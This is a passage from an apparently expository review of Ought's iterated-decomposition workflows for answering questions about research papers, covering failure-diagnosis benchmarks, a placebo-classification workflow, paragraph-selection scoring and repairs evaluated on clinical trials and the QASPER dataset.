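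Zhang and colleagues then gave the same runs, now known as the Who&When benchmark, to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tested three methods of finding the mistake. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly picked the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longer runs, the step-by-step method's accuracy at naming the step rose from 8% to 12% when GPT-4o first read everything to name the agent and then checked only that agent's actions.

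Later methods have done much better. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the exact step the experts chose.

| Method | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Mostly longer runs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues | 26% | 12% |
| Always naming the first step (short runs) or the last (longer runs) | 16% | 12% |
| Best published result cited by Naagarajan and Streif | 52% | 28% |
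| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, tested on half of the runs | 48% | 34% |

The second row matters because a method can score well without reading the run. On three of the sets of customer service runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those runs had no decisive step, so the labels marked where the system gave up, which was nearly always the last step. High accuracy at finding faults is therefore hard to judge without knowing how accurate a fixed guess would be on the same runs.

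Developers using iterated decomposition have some advantages over the models in these tests, including access to the reference answer. In Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step test, giving GPT-4o the correct answer raised its accuracy from 15% to 26% on the short runs but didn't help on the longer ones.

They also have the inputs to each step, which the Who&When logs leave out. Chen and colleagues judged that this omission made at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with full records and had a model look for the faulty step in each. Its accuracy was 30% with the full records, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when they also removed background information such as how the system was set up. Accuracy rose to 33% when the model could re-run parts of the system to check possible diagnoses. These results support Ought's decision to record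 whole prompts as well as replies.

Finally, a developer doesn't need to diagnose every run correctly. GPT-4o was poor at diagnosing individual runs, but when Zhang and colleagues added up its diagnoses of the longer runs, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault. A rough tally might be enough to decide whether to work on selection or generation first.

Finding every error in a run is harder in some ways than finding only the decisive one. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 runs of web research and software repair, in which experts marked 841 errors. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type of error right only 11% of the time. Length was part of the problem. The software runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and several models couldn't process them.

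Splitting up the job makes a model much more accurate when it flags failed steps. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave the TRAIL runs to GPT-5.4. When it read a whole run at once, the experts had marked 29% of the steps it flagged in the web research runs and 7% in the software runs. When it judged each step separately, as part of a system that also assessed the run as a whole, the figures were 82% and 86%. The experts had marked errors in 29% of all the steps in TRAIL, so flagging steps at random would score about 29% overall.

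A model that was nearly useless on the whole trace did well on the pieces, which seems to support factored cognition. However, Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and their measure doesn't count the errors that the model missed. In an example they describe in detail, judging the steps separately revealed a badly formed command and some invented figures, but only the assessment of the whole run revealed poor retrieval. Poor retrieval also caused Ought's 51 false negatives. It can be hard to spot in a single step because a paragraph about the wrong arm can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the alternatives. A developer could address this problem by giving the model the reference answer and asking, for each step, whether the information needed for that answer was still there.

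A model trained to find faults works well on familiar systems. The one in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact failing step 82% of the time on task sets it hadn't trained on. On agent frameworks (the software that organises an agent's steps) it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 49%, no better than always naming the last step. Each new workflow has its own structure, so a developer might see accuracy closer to 49%.

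Such training needs many labelled failures, which researchers can now produce in bulk. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known without relying on experts, who can disagree about it. But real runs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked error in 81% of the TRAIL runs they examined.

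The newest models can find errors in written reasoning without being told the correct answer. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read failed attempts at reasoning problems and marked the passages where the reasoning went wrong. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48 marked passages and agreed that 42 contained an error. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes. The check also could not detect errors that GPT-6 Astra had overlooked.

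None of these tests used fixed workflows like Ought's, which should be easier to diagnose because they have only a few kinds of step in a known order. A current model could plausibly sort the errors on a task like adherence and identify the step most often at fault. The developer can then test that diagnosis by supplying the correct output for the suspected step on a few dozen cases. If the final answers stay wrong, the model has picked the wrong step or found only part of the problem.

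## Worked example: identifying placebos in clinical trials

A comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than a comparison with no treatment, especially if participants can't tell which they are getting. People who review trials therefore want to know whether each trial used a placebo and what it was. Ought's first workflow for these two questions was the Elicit baseline, which answered from one paragraph of the paper. Ought presented its work on the placebo question at an online "lab meeting" in September 2022, and Reppert and colleagues later published the diagnosis, the final workflow and the scores.

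### Fourteen missed placebos

The baseline classified 34 of 48 test trials correctly (71%) and described the placebo correctly in 5 of 20 (25%). All 14 classification errors were missed placebos. If the 20 trials in the description test are all the placebo trials among the 48, the baseline recognised only 6 of them, and always answering "no placebo" would have been correct for 58% of the 48 trials.

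In all 14 cases, the selection step missed the part of the paper that most clearly stated there was a placebo. In 10, the paragraph it chose contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other 4, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the generation step failed to conclude that there was one.

The vitamin C trial, where the selected paragraph came from the discussion section, is one of those 4. A reader could have learned what the placebo was from the abstract or from the methods section, which explains how hospital pharmacies prepared the infusion bags, but the ranking model, monoT5, selected neither. Similarly, in a trial of the hormone oxytocin, the selected paragraph called the study "placebo-controlled", but the description of the placebo, a nasal spray with every ingredient except the oxytocin, was elsewhere in the paper.

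In both trials, the model may have treated a paragraph that didn't describe the placebo as one that didn't answer the question.

The baseline tried to describe a placebo only if it had first found one, so the 14 misclassified trials account for 14 of its 15 description failures. Ought had to repair both classification and selection to fix these, because in each case selection had also missed the passages needed to describe the placebo. A better description step alone would have raised the score from 25% to at most 30%, because the baseline already correctly described 5 of the 6 placebos it recognised.

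Fourteen errors in 48 trials matches the baseline's test score, so Ought seems to have looked at held-out trials for this diagnosis, as it did for adherence. It got the ideas for the redesign by reading papers in a separate development set.

### The redesigned workflow

Ought wanted to find evidence of placebos more reliably without starting to report them in trials that had none. The team noticed that almost all the development papers clearly described the trial's arms, and that if there was a placebo, one arm was usually clearly labelled as such. They also noticed that a paper often has many relevant paragraphs, which sometimes contradict each other. The new workflow can reach a verdict in two ways, one based on each observation.

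The first route follows the way the developers themselves worked out the answer:

1. Find the paragraphs that best explain what the trial arms were. The model sees two paragraphs at a time and picks the one that better answers the question. The program repeats this until it knows which few paragraphs are best.
2. Give those paragraphs to the model and ask it to name the arms.
3. Describe each arm in the same way, this time ranking the paragraphs by their relevance to that arm.
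4. Ask whether any arm looks like a placebo. The prompt tells the model to give its reasoning and to answer "Unclear" if it is unsure.
5. If an arm does look like a placebo, ask whether participants could tell which arm they were in. If they could, the route returns "Unclear", because a placebo is supposed to prevent exactly that.

Ought calls the combination of the first two steps "rank and answer". The ranking compares paragraphs with each other, whereas monoT5 scores each one separately. A paragraph that only mentions the placebo group can look like a good answer until the model compares it with one that describes what the group received.

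Pairwise ranking takes far fewer model calls if it is run as a knockout tournament. In a paper with 50 paragraphs, comparing every pair would take 1,225 calls. A tournament finds the best paragraph in 49, and a few more comparisons among the paragraphs that lost to it find the second best. Finding the top three would take about 60 calls. A trial with two arms needs four such rankings: one to name the arms, one to describe each of the two arms, and one to describe the placebo. That makes about 240 calls in total, compared with the baseline's single call to the large model.

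The second route is simpler. The program shows the model one paragraph at a time and asks whether, based on that paragraph, the paper used a placebo. The model reasons step by step and then answers, and it can say "Unclear". Ordinary code combines the answers:

```
if any paragraph gave "No":          return "No"
otherwise, if any gave "Yes":        return "Yes"
otherwise:                           return "No"
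```

This route no longer depends on finding the best paragraph. In the vitamin C trial, the paragraph the baseline selected would probably have been enough because it mentions a placebo group, and so would many others in the paper. Giving priority to "No" helps with papers like the waiting-list trial's, where the only mention of a placebo is that there wasn't one.

The drawback is that one mistaken "No" outweighs any number of correct answers. Suppose the model wrongly answered "No" for 1 paragraph in 100, independently. A placebo paper with 50 paragraphs would then have about a 40% chance of containing at least one such mistake, and the route would miss the placebo. At 1 paragraph in 1,000, the chance would be about 5%. The rule can work only if the model hardly ever answers "No" by mistake. The "Unclear" option is important because most paragraphs in a paper have nothing to do with the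 placebo, and a model that had to choose between "Yes" and "No" would probably answer "No" to many of them.

Finally, the workflow merges the two verdicts. It returns "Yes" if either route says "Yes" and the other doesn't contradict it, and "No" otherwise. This rule sounds even-handed, but the paragraph route can return only "Yes" or "No". Taken literally, the rule has these results:

| Verdict from paragraphs | Verdict from arms | Final answer |
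|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or Unclear | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes, Unclear or No | No |

So the arm route can overrule a "Yes" from the paragraphs, but it can't rescue a placebo that the paragraphs missed.

Ought reused rank and answer to describe the placebo. The information is often scattered through a paper, so the workflow ranks the paragraphs by their relevance to what the placebo was and gives the model several of the top-ranked ones.

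### The azithromycin trial, step by step

Reppert and colleagues illustrate the final workflow with a simplified run on the paper that Ought's tutorial used. *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey et al., 2018) reports a trial of whether offering the antibiotic azithromycin to all young children in a community twice a year would reduce deaths. The researchers randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to the antibiotic or a placebo.

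The program's first step was to identify the trial's arms. In one comparison, the model had to choose between paragraph 7, about earlier campaigns that gave out azithromycin to treat an eye disease, and paragraph 12, about assigning communities to azithromycin or placebo. It correctly chose paragraph 12.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Rank the paragraphs on what the arms were | Paragraph 12, then paragraph 1, and so on |
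| Name the arms | Azithromycin and placebo |
| Describe the first arm | Communities that received the oral antibiotic |
| Describe the second arm | Communities that received the vehicle of the drug (the liquid that carries it) in an identical bottle |
| Does any arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
| Ask each paragraph whether there was a placebo | Yes, Unclear, and so on |
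| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Merged verdict | Yes |
| Describe the placebo | The vehicle of the oral suspension, in bottles with the same labels as the azithromycin |

The final classification and description are correct, but one step is wrong. Participants could not tell which arm they were in. Keenan and colleagues also kept this information from observers, investigators and the people who cleaned the data. The placebo looked the same as the drug, and its bottles and labels were identical. In each country, the researchers gave every community one of ten letters, five for azithromycin and five for placebo, and few people knew which letters stood for which treatment.

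The follow-up question continued the same prompt, which already included the detail that the second arm received its liquid in an identical bottle. A careful person with only that prompt would have answered that participants probably couldn't tell, so by Ought's standard the recipe was sound at this point and the agent did the step badly. A developer might reword the question, or rank the paragraphs again to find what the paper reports about blinding.

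The mistake turned a "Yes" from the arms into "Unclear". The merging rule doesn't count "Unclear" as a contradiction, so the verdict from the paragraphs stood and the final answer didn't change. Someone who checked only final answers would have marked this run correct.

### Where the improvement came from

Ought compared the final workflow with the baseline and three other methods. The counts of correct answers in brackets follow from the published percentages.

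| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 71% (34) | 25% (5) |
| "Not mentioned" selection | 65% (31) | 10% (2) |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% (33) | 30% (6) |
| Final workflow | 98% (47) | 65% (13) |
| Keyword rule | 94% (45) | 10% (2) |

Classification reached 98%, and from the traces Reppert and colleagues found that the improvement came almost entirely from the route that checked every paragraph. A developer who had only the scores might well have credited the arm route, which was more elaborate and closer to how the developers read a paper. But whenever the arm route tentatively identified a placebo, it then found that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and ended with "Unclear". The error in the azithromycin run was one example. Because the arm route gave the same answer every time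 a placebo arm came up, it provided no information, even in the trials where that answer was right.

Under the merging rule, the arm route could have improved the score only by overruling a mistaken "Yes" from the paragraph route, and the traces suggest that this seldom or never mattered. Ought could probably have deleted the whole arm route, along with most of the pairwise comparisons, and lost little or nothing on classification. Running the paragraph route alone on the same trials would test this, but Reppert and colleagues report no score for it.

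Replacing monoT5 with a stronger model can't by itself explain the gain from asking about every paragraph. The "not mentioned" method also runs text-davinci-002 on every paragraph, favoring those where the model assigns a low probability to replying that the answer isn't mentioned. Ought found this method very useful in its other case studies, but here it did slightly worse than the baseline. The final workflow asked a narrower question about each paragraph, whether there was a placebo, and used all the answers to reach its verdict.

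Rank and answer did well at description, with 13 correct answers to the baseline's 5, so the arm route's failure is not evidence against it. The workflow misclassified only one of the 48 trials, so in at least 6 of the 7 descriptions it still got wrong, it had detected the placebo but described it badly. The next round of the loop would start with the traces of those runs, to see whether the ranking had missed a relevant paragraph or the model had overlooked something in the paragraphs it received.

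### Putting the paper in one prompt

The simplest alternative is to skip selection and give the model as much of the paper as possible. Ought filled text-davinci-002's prompt with as much of each paper as would fit while leaving room for the answer, asked whether the study was placebo-controlled, and told the model to think step by step. In two further questions, Ought asked it to sum up its answer as "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", and then to describe the placebo in one sentence.

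This method scored about the same as the baseline on both parts of the task. One possible reason is that the length limit cut off the end of long papers. That can't be the whole explanation, because papers often mention the placebo early. Keenan and colleagues mention it in their abstract and describe it within roughly the first thousand words, and the abstract of the vitamin C paper contains the full answer. Text-davinci-002 was probably also bad at using details from a long prompt. Asking about one paragraph at a time avoids that weakness.

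Reppert and colleagues also objected that, with the single prompt, nobody can tell which part of the paper the answer came from. In the final workflow, a developer who doubts a "Yes" can read the paragraphs that produced it.

### A keyword rule nearly as good

The success of the paragraph route made Ought wonder whether a much simpler program could do the same job. The team wrote one that uses no language model:

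1. If the paper contains a term like "open-label", answer that there was no placebo.
2. Otherwise, if it contains a word like "placebo", answer that there was one, and give the first sentence with a match as the description.
3. If it contains neither, answer that there was no placebo.

This rule classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, two fewer than the final workflow and far more than the baseline or the single prompt. For example, it would have got the vitamin C trial right because that paper uses the word "placebo" throughout and never "open-label".

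The close scores are less surprising because the keyword rule resembles the code that combines the paragraph answers. Both look first for any sign that there was no placebo, then for any sign that there was one, and answer "No" if they find neither. The workflow has a language model judge each paragraph, while the keyword rule matches words, so the model should do better on cases like the waiting-list trial. But nearly all the papers in Ought's dataset that used a placebo said so explicitly, which left few trials where understanding the sentence made a difference.

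The keyword rule got only 2 of 20 placebo descriptions right, because the first sentence containing the word "placebo" usually doesn't explain what the placebo was. In the azithromycin paper, that sentence is in the abstract and reports only that communities received either azithromycin or placebo. The details about the liquid and the bottles come later. Keyword matching cannot identify the later sentence as the better description, or combine two passages when the answer needs both.

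Ought responded to the classification result by saying that keywords wouldn't work for harder and vaguer questions. For instance, researchers discuss adherence in many ways. One of Ought's example papers reports that everyone in the intervention group "initiated gameplay", and another reports that 49 of 63 participants completed six weeks of treatment. Neither passage uses the word "adherence", and a list of keywords broad enough to catch both would also match much irrelevant text.

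This is a reasonable defence of using language models for such questions, but it doesn't make the classification result more impressive. Three lines of word matching could have achieved most of the 27-point gain over the baseline, so the gain reflects the weakness of the baseline more than the ability of the new workflow. Developers should try a rule like this before building anything elaborate, because if the rule scores 94%, a more elaborate workflow can add at most 6 percentage points.

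The description score is better evidence for the workflow, since none of the simpler methods got more than 6 of the 20 right. Even so, Ought doesn't report trying an obvious middle course: collecting every paragraph that contains the word "placebo" and having the model write the description from those. That would have replaced the dozens of pairwise comparisons behind each description with a text search, and might have worked about as well. But it would have been useful only for placebos, whereas Elicit's users could ask any question about a paper.

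## General repairs tested on trial participation and NLP papers

Elicit offered only about 20 ready-made questions about a paper, so Ought also wanted repairs that would work for other questions users asked. It developed them on a second task, about who took part in a trial, and then tested the best ones on papers from a different field, NLP.

### The participant-flow task

Many trial reports include a CONSORT diagram, a standard flow chart that follows participants from enrolment to the final analysis. In Ought's experience, about half of recent randomized trials have one, and it is very often incomplete. A program that could fill in the whole diagram for any trial would save reviewers a lot of searching. Reppert and colleagues took on a smaller version of that job, with three parts:

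- name the trials in the paper;
- name the arms of each trial;
- describe the adherence in each arm.

Reviewers need to know a study's trials and arms to understand what the researchers did. They also need to know about adherence to interpret the result, since a treatment may have had little effect because few people kept to it.

Adherence is the hardest part because it usually takes a sentence or two to describe and is more subjective to grade. Ought thought that methods that worked for adherence might also work for other vague questions.

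Ought started again from the Elicit baseline, which scored 40% on trials, 55% on arms and 53% on adherence. The oracle test had shown that selection was the bigger problem on adherence, so Ought worked on selection first.

### Training a small model to select paragraphs

Training a model to recognise relevant paragraphs can improve selection, but each new question needs its own training examples. Ought therefore favoured methods that would take an expert at most a few hours of labelling.

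Ought used T-Few, a training method for small datasets that Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, developed using 20 to 70 examples per task. It starts from an existing language model, in this case T0-3B, which has three billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). T-Few leaves these parameters alone and learns a small set of extra numbers that rescale some of the values inside the model:

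x → l ⊙ x

Here x is a list of values that the model computes while producing its answer, l is a learned list of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies each value in x by the number in the same position in l. A learned number above 1 strengthens a value, and one close to 0 almost removes it. Because the learned lists are small, one copy of T0-3B can serve many questions, with different lists for each. Liu and colleagues also fixed the training settings in advance, so the developer doesn't have to set examples aside to tune them.

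Examples were hard to find because most paragraphs in a paper have nothing to do with adherence. Ought ran several weak classifiers, including monoT5, over thousands of papers and selected the paragraphs that all of them flagged as relevant. Experts then corrected the labels. The paragraphs they rejected were useful negative examples because every weak classifier had wrongly flagged them. But the experts never saw relevant paragraphs that the weak classifiers missed, so Ought expected the trained model to have trouble with less obvious cases.

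Training raised the model's accuracy at selection from 72% to 94% on held-out adherence examples. Ought also measured F1, this time counting relevant paragraphs instead of shared words. The Elicit baseline scored 0.10 and the trained T0-3B scored 0.77.

The baseline was at a disadvantage because it could select only one paragraph. If a paper has four relevant paragraphs, the baseline's recall can be at most 0.25 and its F1 at most 0.4. Still, 0.10 is so low that the baseline must usually have picked the wrong paragraph.

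Ought examined nine wrong answers from the development set and found that in six of them, the trained model had missed the paragraphs with the answer. It therefore tried looser rules for keeping paragraphs. In one version, the model judged each sentence separately, with the paragraph as context, and the program kept the paragraph if any sentence passed. In another, the program asked the question in several wordings and kept the paragraph if the model answered "yes" to any of them. Rules like these miss fewer relevant paragraphs but let in more irrelevant ones.

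Ought eventually moved on to methods that needed no training data and made it easier to see why the workflow selected a paragraph. Reppert and colleagues don't give the accuracy of final answers with the trained model, so it's unclear how much the better selection would have helped. They would consider training again for tasks that are hard to describe but easy to find examples of, or when running a large model on every paragraph costs too much.

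Ought also tried writing elaborate prompts. One imitated a textbook on judging medical studies, with worked exercises on adherence and a final exercise for the model to complete. Ought found that this framing discouraged the model from making things up, since answers to textbook exercises rarely go beyond the text provided. Another prompt imitated a statistics forum and included a question whose best reply was that 9 of 108 participants dropped out, so 91.7% completed the study. These prompts did considerably better than plain instructions, but Ought didn't evaluate them systematically. Each was specific to one question, and Ought expected such prompts to be less necessary with future models.

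### The "not mentioned" score

Ought based the selection method it kept on the generation prompt, which instructs text-davinci-002 to reply with the fixed sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" if it can't answer. The generation step was fairly good at giving this reply in the right cases, so Ought used the same ability to select paragraphs.

For each paragraph, the program builds almost the same prompt and adds the fixed sentence at the end, as if the model had already replied with it. The model then returns the probability that it would have given to each token of that sentence. If the tokens are x₁ to xₜ, the score is

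score = exp[ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the prompt and x₁ to xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over all t tokens. In other words, the program averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and then undoes the logarithm. The result lies between 0 and 1. A high score means that the model finds the "not mentioned" reply natural, so the paragraph is probably irrelevant. A low score means that the model would rather say something else, probably because the paragraph contains an answer.

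Suppose the question is how closely the yoga group in a trial followed the programme, and the paper contains these two invented paragraphs:

- Paragraph A: "Of the 60 people assigned to yoga, 54 attended at least ten of the twelve classes."
- Paragraph B: "Classes took place in a community hall and lasted 45 minutes."

The fixed sentence has 11 words. If each word is one token, the calculation might look like this:

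| | Paragraph A | Paragraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "answer" | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Probability of each of the other nine words | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −5.58 | −0.32 |
| Average (sum divided by 11) | −0.507 | −0.029 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Paragraph A has the lower score, so it ranks as more relevant. After reading it, the model would probably start its answer with the attendance figure, which makes "The" an unlikely first word. Once the sentence has begun, the model can easily predict the rest whichever paragraph it has read, because the instructions contain the sentence word for word.

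Nearly all the information in this example is therefore in the first two words, and averaging over all 11 narrows the gap between the paragraphs. The averages are 0.60 and 0.97, while the model gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.4% after paragraph A and 72% after paragraph B. Averaging doesn't affect the ranking, since the sentence is the same for every paragraph, but a developer has to look at real scores to set a sensible cut-off. Ought set one cut-off this way, slightly favouring recall, and used it for all its questions.

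Ought's *Finding relevant paragraphs* describes the tutorial version of selection, in which the program asks the model directly whether a paragraph answers the question. For the "not mentioned" score, the program instead prompts the model to answer the question and measures how likely it is to reply with the fixed "not mentioned" sentence. The developer can also look at the most likely alternative reply to see what the model treated as relevant. For paragraph A, that would presumably be the 54 people who attended.

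The new score handled subtle differences better than monoT5, which often picked a paragraph about adherence in the wrong trial arm. In many of these cases, the new score was higher for a paragraph about the right arm that only alluded to adherence.

Ought also changed the workflow to give the generation step all paragraphs on the relevant side of the threshold, in their original order, instead of just one. If they didn't all fit in the prompt, the workflow could drop the least relevant ones. On adherence, recall rose from 0.09 to 0.76, without any training examples.

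Accuracy rose from 40% to 55% on trials, from 55% to 78% on arms and from 53% to 61% on adherence. On placebos, the same method had done slightly worse than the baseline. The adherence gain, about 11 of the 135 arms, is small for such a large rise in recall. One reason is that 79 of the arms had no adherence information, so extra paragraphs could only cause mistakes there. Another is that the generation step hadn't changed, and it had reached only 77% even with the correct paragraphs.

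### Pruning the selected paragraphs

The selection step now let through a lot of irrelevant text. On the trials question, its precision was 0.14, so about six of every seven selected paragraphs were irrelevant. This is partly because the program scores each paragraph separately, so it can't detect when two paragraphs repeat each other or when one answers the question much better than the rest.

To address this, Ought added a pruning step in which the model saw all the selected paragraphs together and chose the ones needed to answer the question. On the trials question, this doubled precision to 0.29 but reduced recall from 0.77 to 0.54, a loss of about 30% of the relevant material that selection had found. Ought tried having the model reason in writing first, and also tried giving it examples, but couldn't raise precision without substantially reducing recall.

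### Adding context and demonstrations

The traces also showed generation errors even when selection had found the right paragraphs. Some happened because a paragraph was unclear on its own. For instance, it might mention the arms without identifying the trial. More often, the model lacked information about what kind of answer Ought wanted or how much detail to include. Ought tried a different repair for each problem.

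Ought repaired unclear paragraphs by adding the missing context. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) had defined the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense by itself and keeps its meaning. Ought adapted its prompt from *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model inserted explanations into a passage so that each sentence could stand alone. In Ought's version, the model read a passage and the text before it, then added any missing information in square brackets. One example in the prompt turns "But sometimes she goes too far" into "But sometimes she [Lisa] goes too far", because the previous sentence is about Lisa.

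The brackets let a developer see which words the model added. Ought spot-checked some of these additions in ICE but didn't measure how often they were correct.

Ought used demonstrations to show the model what kind of answer it wanted. For each one, an expert supplies a question, a text, the paragraphs that support an answer, and the answer. The program puts several of these worked examples in the prompt before the real case. The expert doesn't need to know anything about language models or how the workflow divides the task. Ought drew the examples at random from its development set.

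For one trial of food supplements in nursing homes, the workflow without demonstrations answered that both groups had complied well with all the products. The paper also reported how much people consumed, and Ought's reference answer included that figure. With demonstrations, the workflow answered that compliance with the oral supplements was good and that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal. The original prompt already instructed the model to include everything in the excerpt about the answer, but the examples evidently made it clearer that this included figures.

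According to Liu and colleagues, putting k demonstrations in a prompt multiplies the computation by roughly k + 1 if they are about as long as the real case. With text-davinci-002, the demonstrations also took up space that the workflow could have used for paragraphs from the paper.

Ought tried demonstrations in the selection prompt as well, and they worked better if every example contained an answer. Ought had also tried to show the model irrelevant paragraphs by using ones that the expert hadn't marked, but many of these did answer the question.

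### Comparing the repairs with selection alone

All the later versions used the "not mentioned" score for selection, so the table compares them with selection alone rather than with the baseline. The figures in brackets are the differences in percentage points.

| Workflow | Trials | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| "Not mentioned" selection alone | 55% | 78% | 61% |
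| With pruning | 60% (+5) | 70% (−8) | 54% (−7) |
| With demonstrations in selection | 65% (+10) | 72% (−6) | 55% (−6) |
| With demonstrations in selection, and pruning | 55% (0) | 56% (−22) | 58% (−3) |
| With added context | 65% (+10) | 75% (−3) | 54% (−7) |
| With demonstrations in generation | 70% (+15) | 86% (+8) | 70% (+9) |

Every version beat the baseline on every question, but that comparison doesn't show whether each repair added anything to selection. Compared with selection alone, only demonstrations in generation improved accuracy on arms and adherence. The other repairs lowered accuracy on both. On adherence, they lost most of what selection had gained, except for the least harmful one, which lost more than a third.

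Reppert and colleagues make this mistake when they assess added context. They write that it helped the model identify trials and arms, citing scores of 65% on trials and 75% on arms against the baseline's 40% and 55%. But the workflow had already reached 78% on arms before Ought added context. Missing context had seemed to cause the most trouble with arms, so the repair didn't fix the problem it was meant for. They do acknowledge that added context hardly helped with adherence, where most of the relevant paragraphs were already clear and the additions brought in noise.

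The trials column is more favourable to the repairs, though it may rest on less data. The stated number of cases is 50, but 55% of 50 is 27.5, and every figure in the column is a multiple of 5%. That would fit 20 cases, in which case the 5-point gain from pruning would be a single case. (Two of the figures for arms don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50 either.)

Pruning probably did harm because the generation step could ignore an irrelevant paragraph but couldn't recover a missing one. The drop on adherence was 7 points, or about 9 arms. A better pruning step might avoid this. *Provence* (2025), from NAVER LABS Europe, trained a model to remove irrelevant text before generation, with little or no loss in answer quality. But its main benefit was shorter prompts, while Ought was hoping for better answers.

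The reason demonstrations helped generation but hurt selection is less clear. The fixed threshold may explain the worse selection results. Several examples that all contain an answer may bias the model toward finding one in the next paragraph too. This would lower the probability of "not mentioned" for every paragraph, so more irrelevant ones would pass the threshold. Resetting the threshold for the new prompt might have fixed this, but Ought reports using the same one throughout.

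Examples with answers could also have led the generation step to report adherence information where there was none. This might partly explain why false positives doubled between the baseline and the best version. Even so, demonstrations in generation raised accuracy on adherence by 9 points, slightly more than the 8 from selection. On arms, selection added 23 points and demonstrations added 8.

Later research on added context has had mixed results. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) tested several ways of preparing documents for search, including on the QASPER papers. Having a language model write a short introduction for each fixed-length piece of text worked less well than cutting the papers at section boundaries and adding nothing. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for a large particle physics experiment, reports that such introductions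 clearly improved search across the experiment's documentation, and helped more than training the search model did.

The difference may depend on whether the program is searching many documents or one. Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which added context helped searches across a collection but hurt searches within a document. Knowing which document a passage comes from is useful in a large collection. Within one paper, that information is the same for every paragraph, so adding it may make the paragraphs harder to tell apart.

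These studies mostly measured search, whereas Ought wanted to make paragraphs easier to answer questions from. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) comes closer to Ought's purpose because it also examined the answers a model wrote from the enriched text. It found no notable difference in quality, so there is little reason to think Ought was just unlucky with this repair.

### Testing the repairs on NLP papers

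Ought had developed all these repairs on clinical trials. To see whether they would work elsewhere, it tried them on QASPER, the public dataset of questions about natural language processing (NLP) papers.

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) presents 5,049 questions on 1,585 NLP papers. Twenty-five people who regularly read such papers looked at a title and abstract and wrote questions that the rest of the paper should answer. Another 51 people read the full papers, wrote the answers and marked the supporting evidence. Because the people asking hadn't read the papers, their questions resemble what a user of Elicit might type in. In a sample of 200 questions, two-thirds applied only to the paper they were written for, such as a question about which dialogue attributes its researchers analysed.

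This is a good test of selection in particular. Among the answerable questions that needed only text, 55.5% had evidence in more than one paragraph, so the Elicit baseline would often have answered from incomplete evidence. Dasigi and colleagues had also run their own version of the oracle test. When they gave a model only the marked evidence instead of full papers, its F1 rose from about 33% to 45%. Poor selection was therefore also a problem for a quite different kind of system.

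Ought sampled 100 questions from QASPER, leaving out those that needed a table or figure. It kept the "not mentioned" score and its threshold unchanged and added no instructions about NLP. It replaced the demonstrations about adherence, which would have been of little use, with randomly chosen questions, supporting paragraphs and answers from elsewhere in QASPER. It didn't test the trained selection model or the effect of adding context.

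| Workflow | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 38% | 15% |
| "Not mentioned" selection alone | 55% | 21% |
| With pruning | 53% | 20% |
| With demonstrations in generation | 69% | 32% |

The rise from 38% to 55% is the clearest evidence that a repair carried over, because Ought did not change the selection method. The further 14-point gain shows that demonstrations help in another field, but only when they come from that field. A developer working on a new kind of question could therefore reuse the selection step immediately but would need an expert to write some examples.

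The QASPER demonstrations covered all sorts of questions, so they can't have taught the model much about any particular one. They probably helped by showing how long and how specific an answer should be. That would agree with *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which found that worked examples of reasoning problems mostly failed to improve newer models' reasoning, and concluded that the examples' main function was to show the expected format. F1 rose from 21% to 32% when Ought added the demonstrations, which also suggests that the answers became closer in style to the experts'.

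Another possible reason is that demonstrations made the model less likely to reply that the answer wasn't mentioned. This would usually help on QASPER, where only about 10% of the answers are that the question can't be answered from the paper. On adherence, though, "not mentioned" was the correct reply for 59% of the arms. This might explain why demonstrations added 14 points on QASPER and only 9 on adherence, but Ought didn't publish the QASPER error count needed to check this.

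Reppert and colleagues say the four methods rank in the same order on QASPER as on participant flow. That's true for arms and adherence, but on trials pruning did better than selection alone. Those two methods differ by only two questions on QASPER, so their order there doesn't mean much. The order of the other methods is more convincing, because on all four tasks selection alone beat the baseline by a large margin, and adding demonstrations to generation beat selection alone by a large margin.

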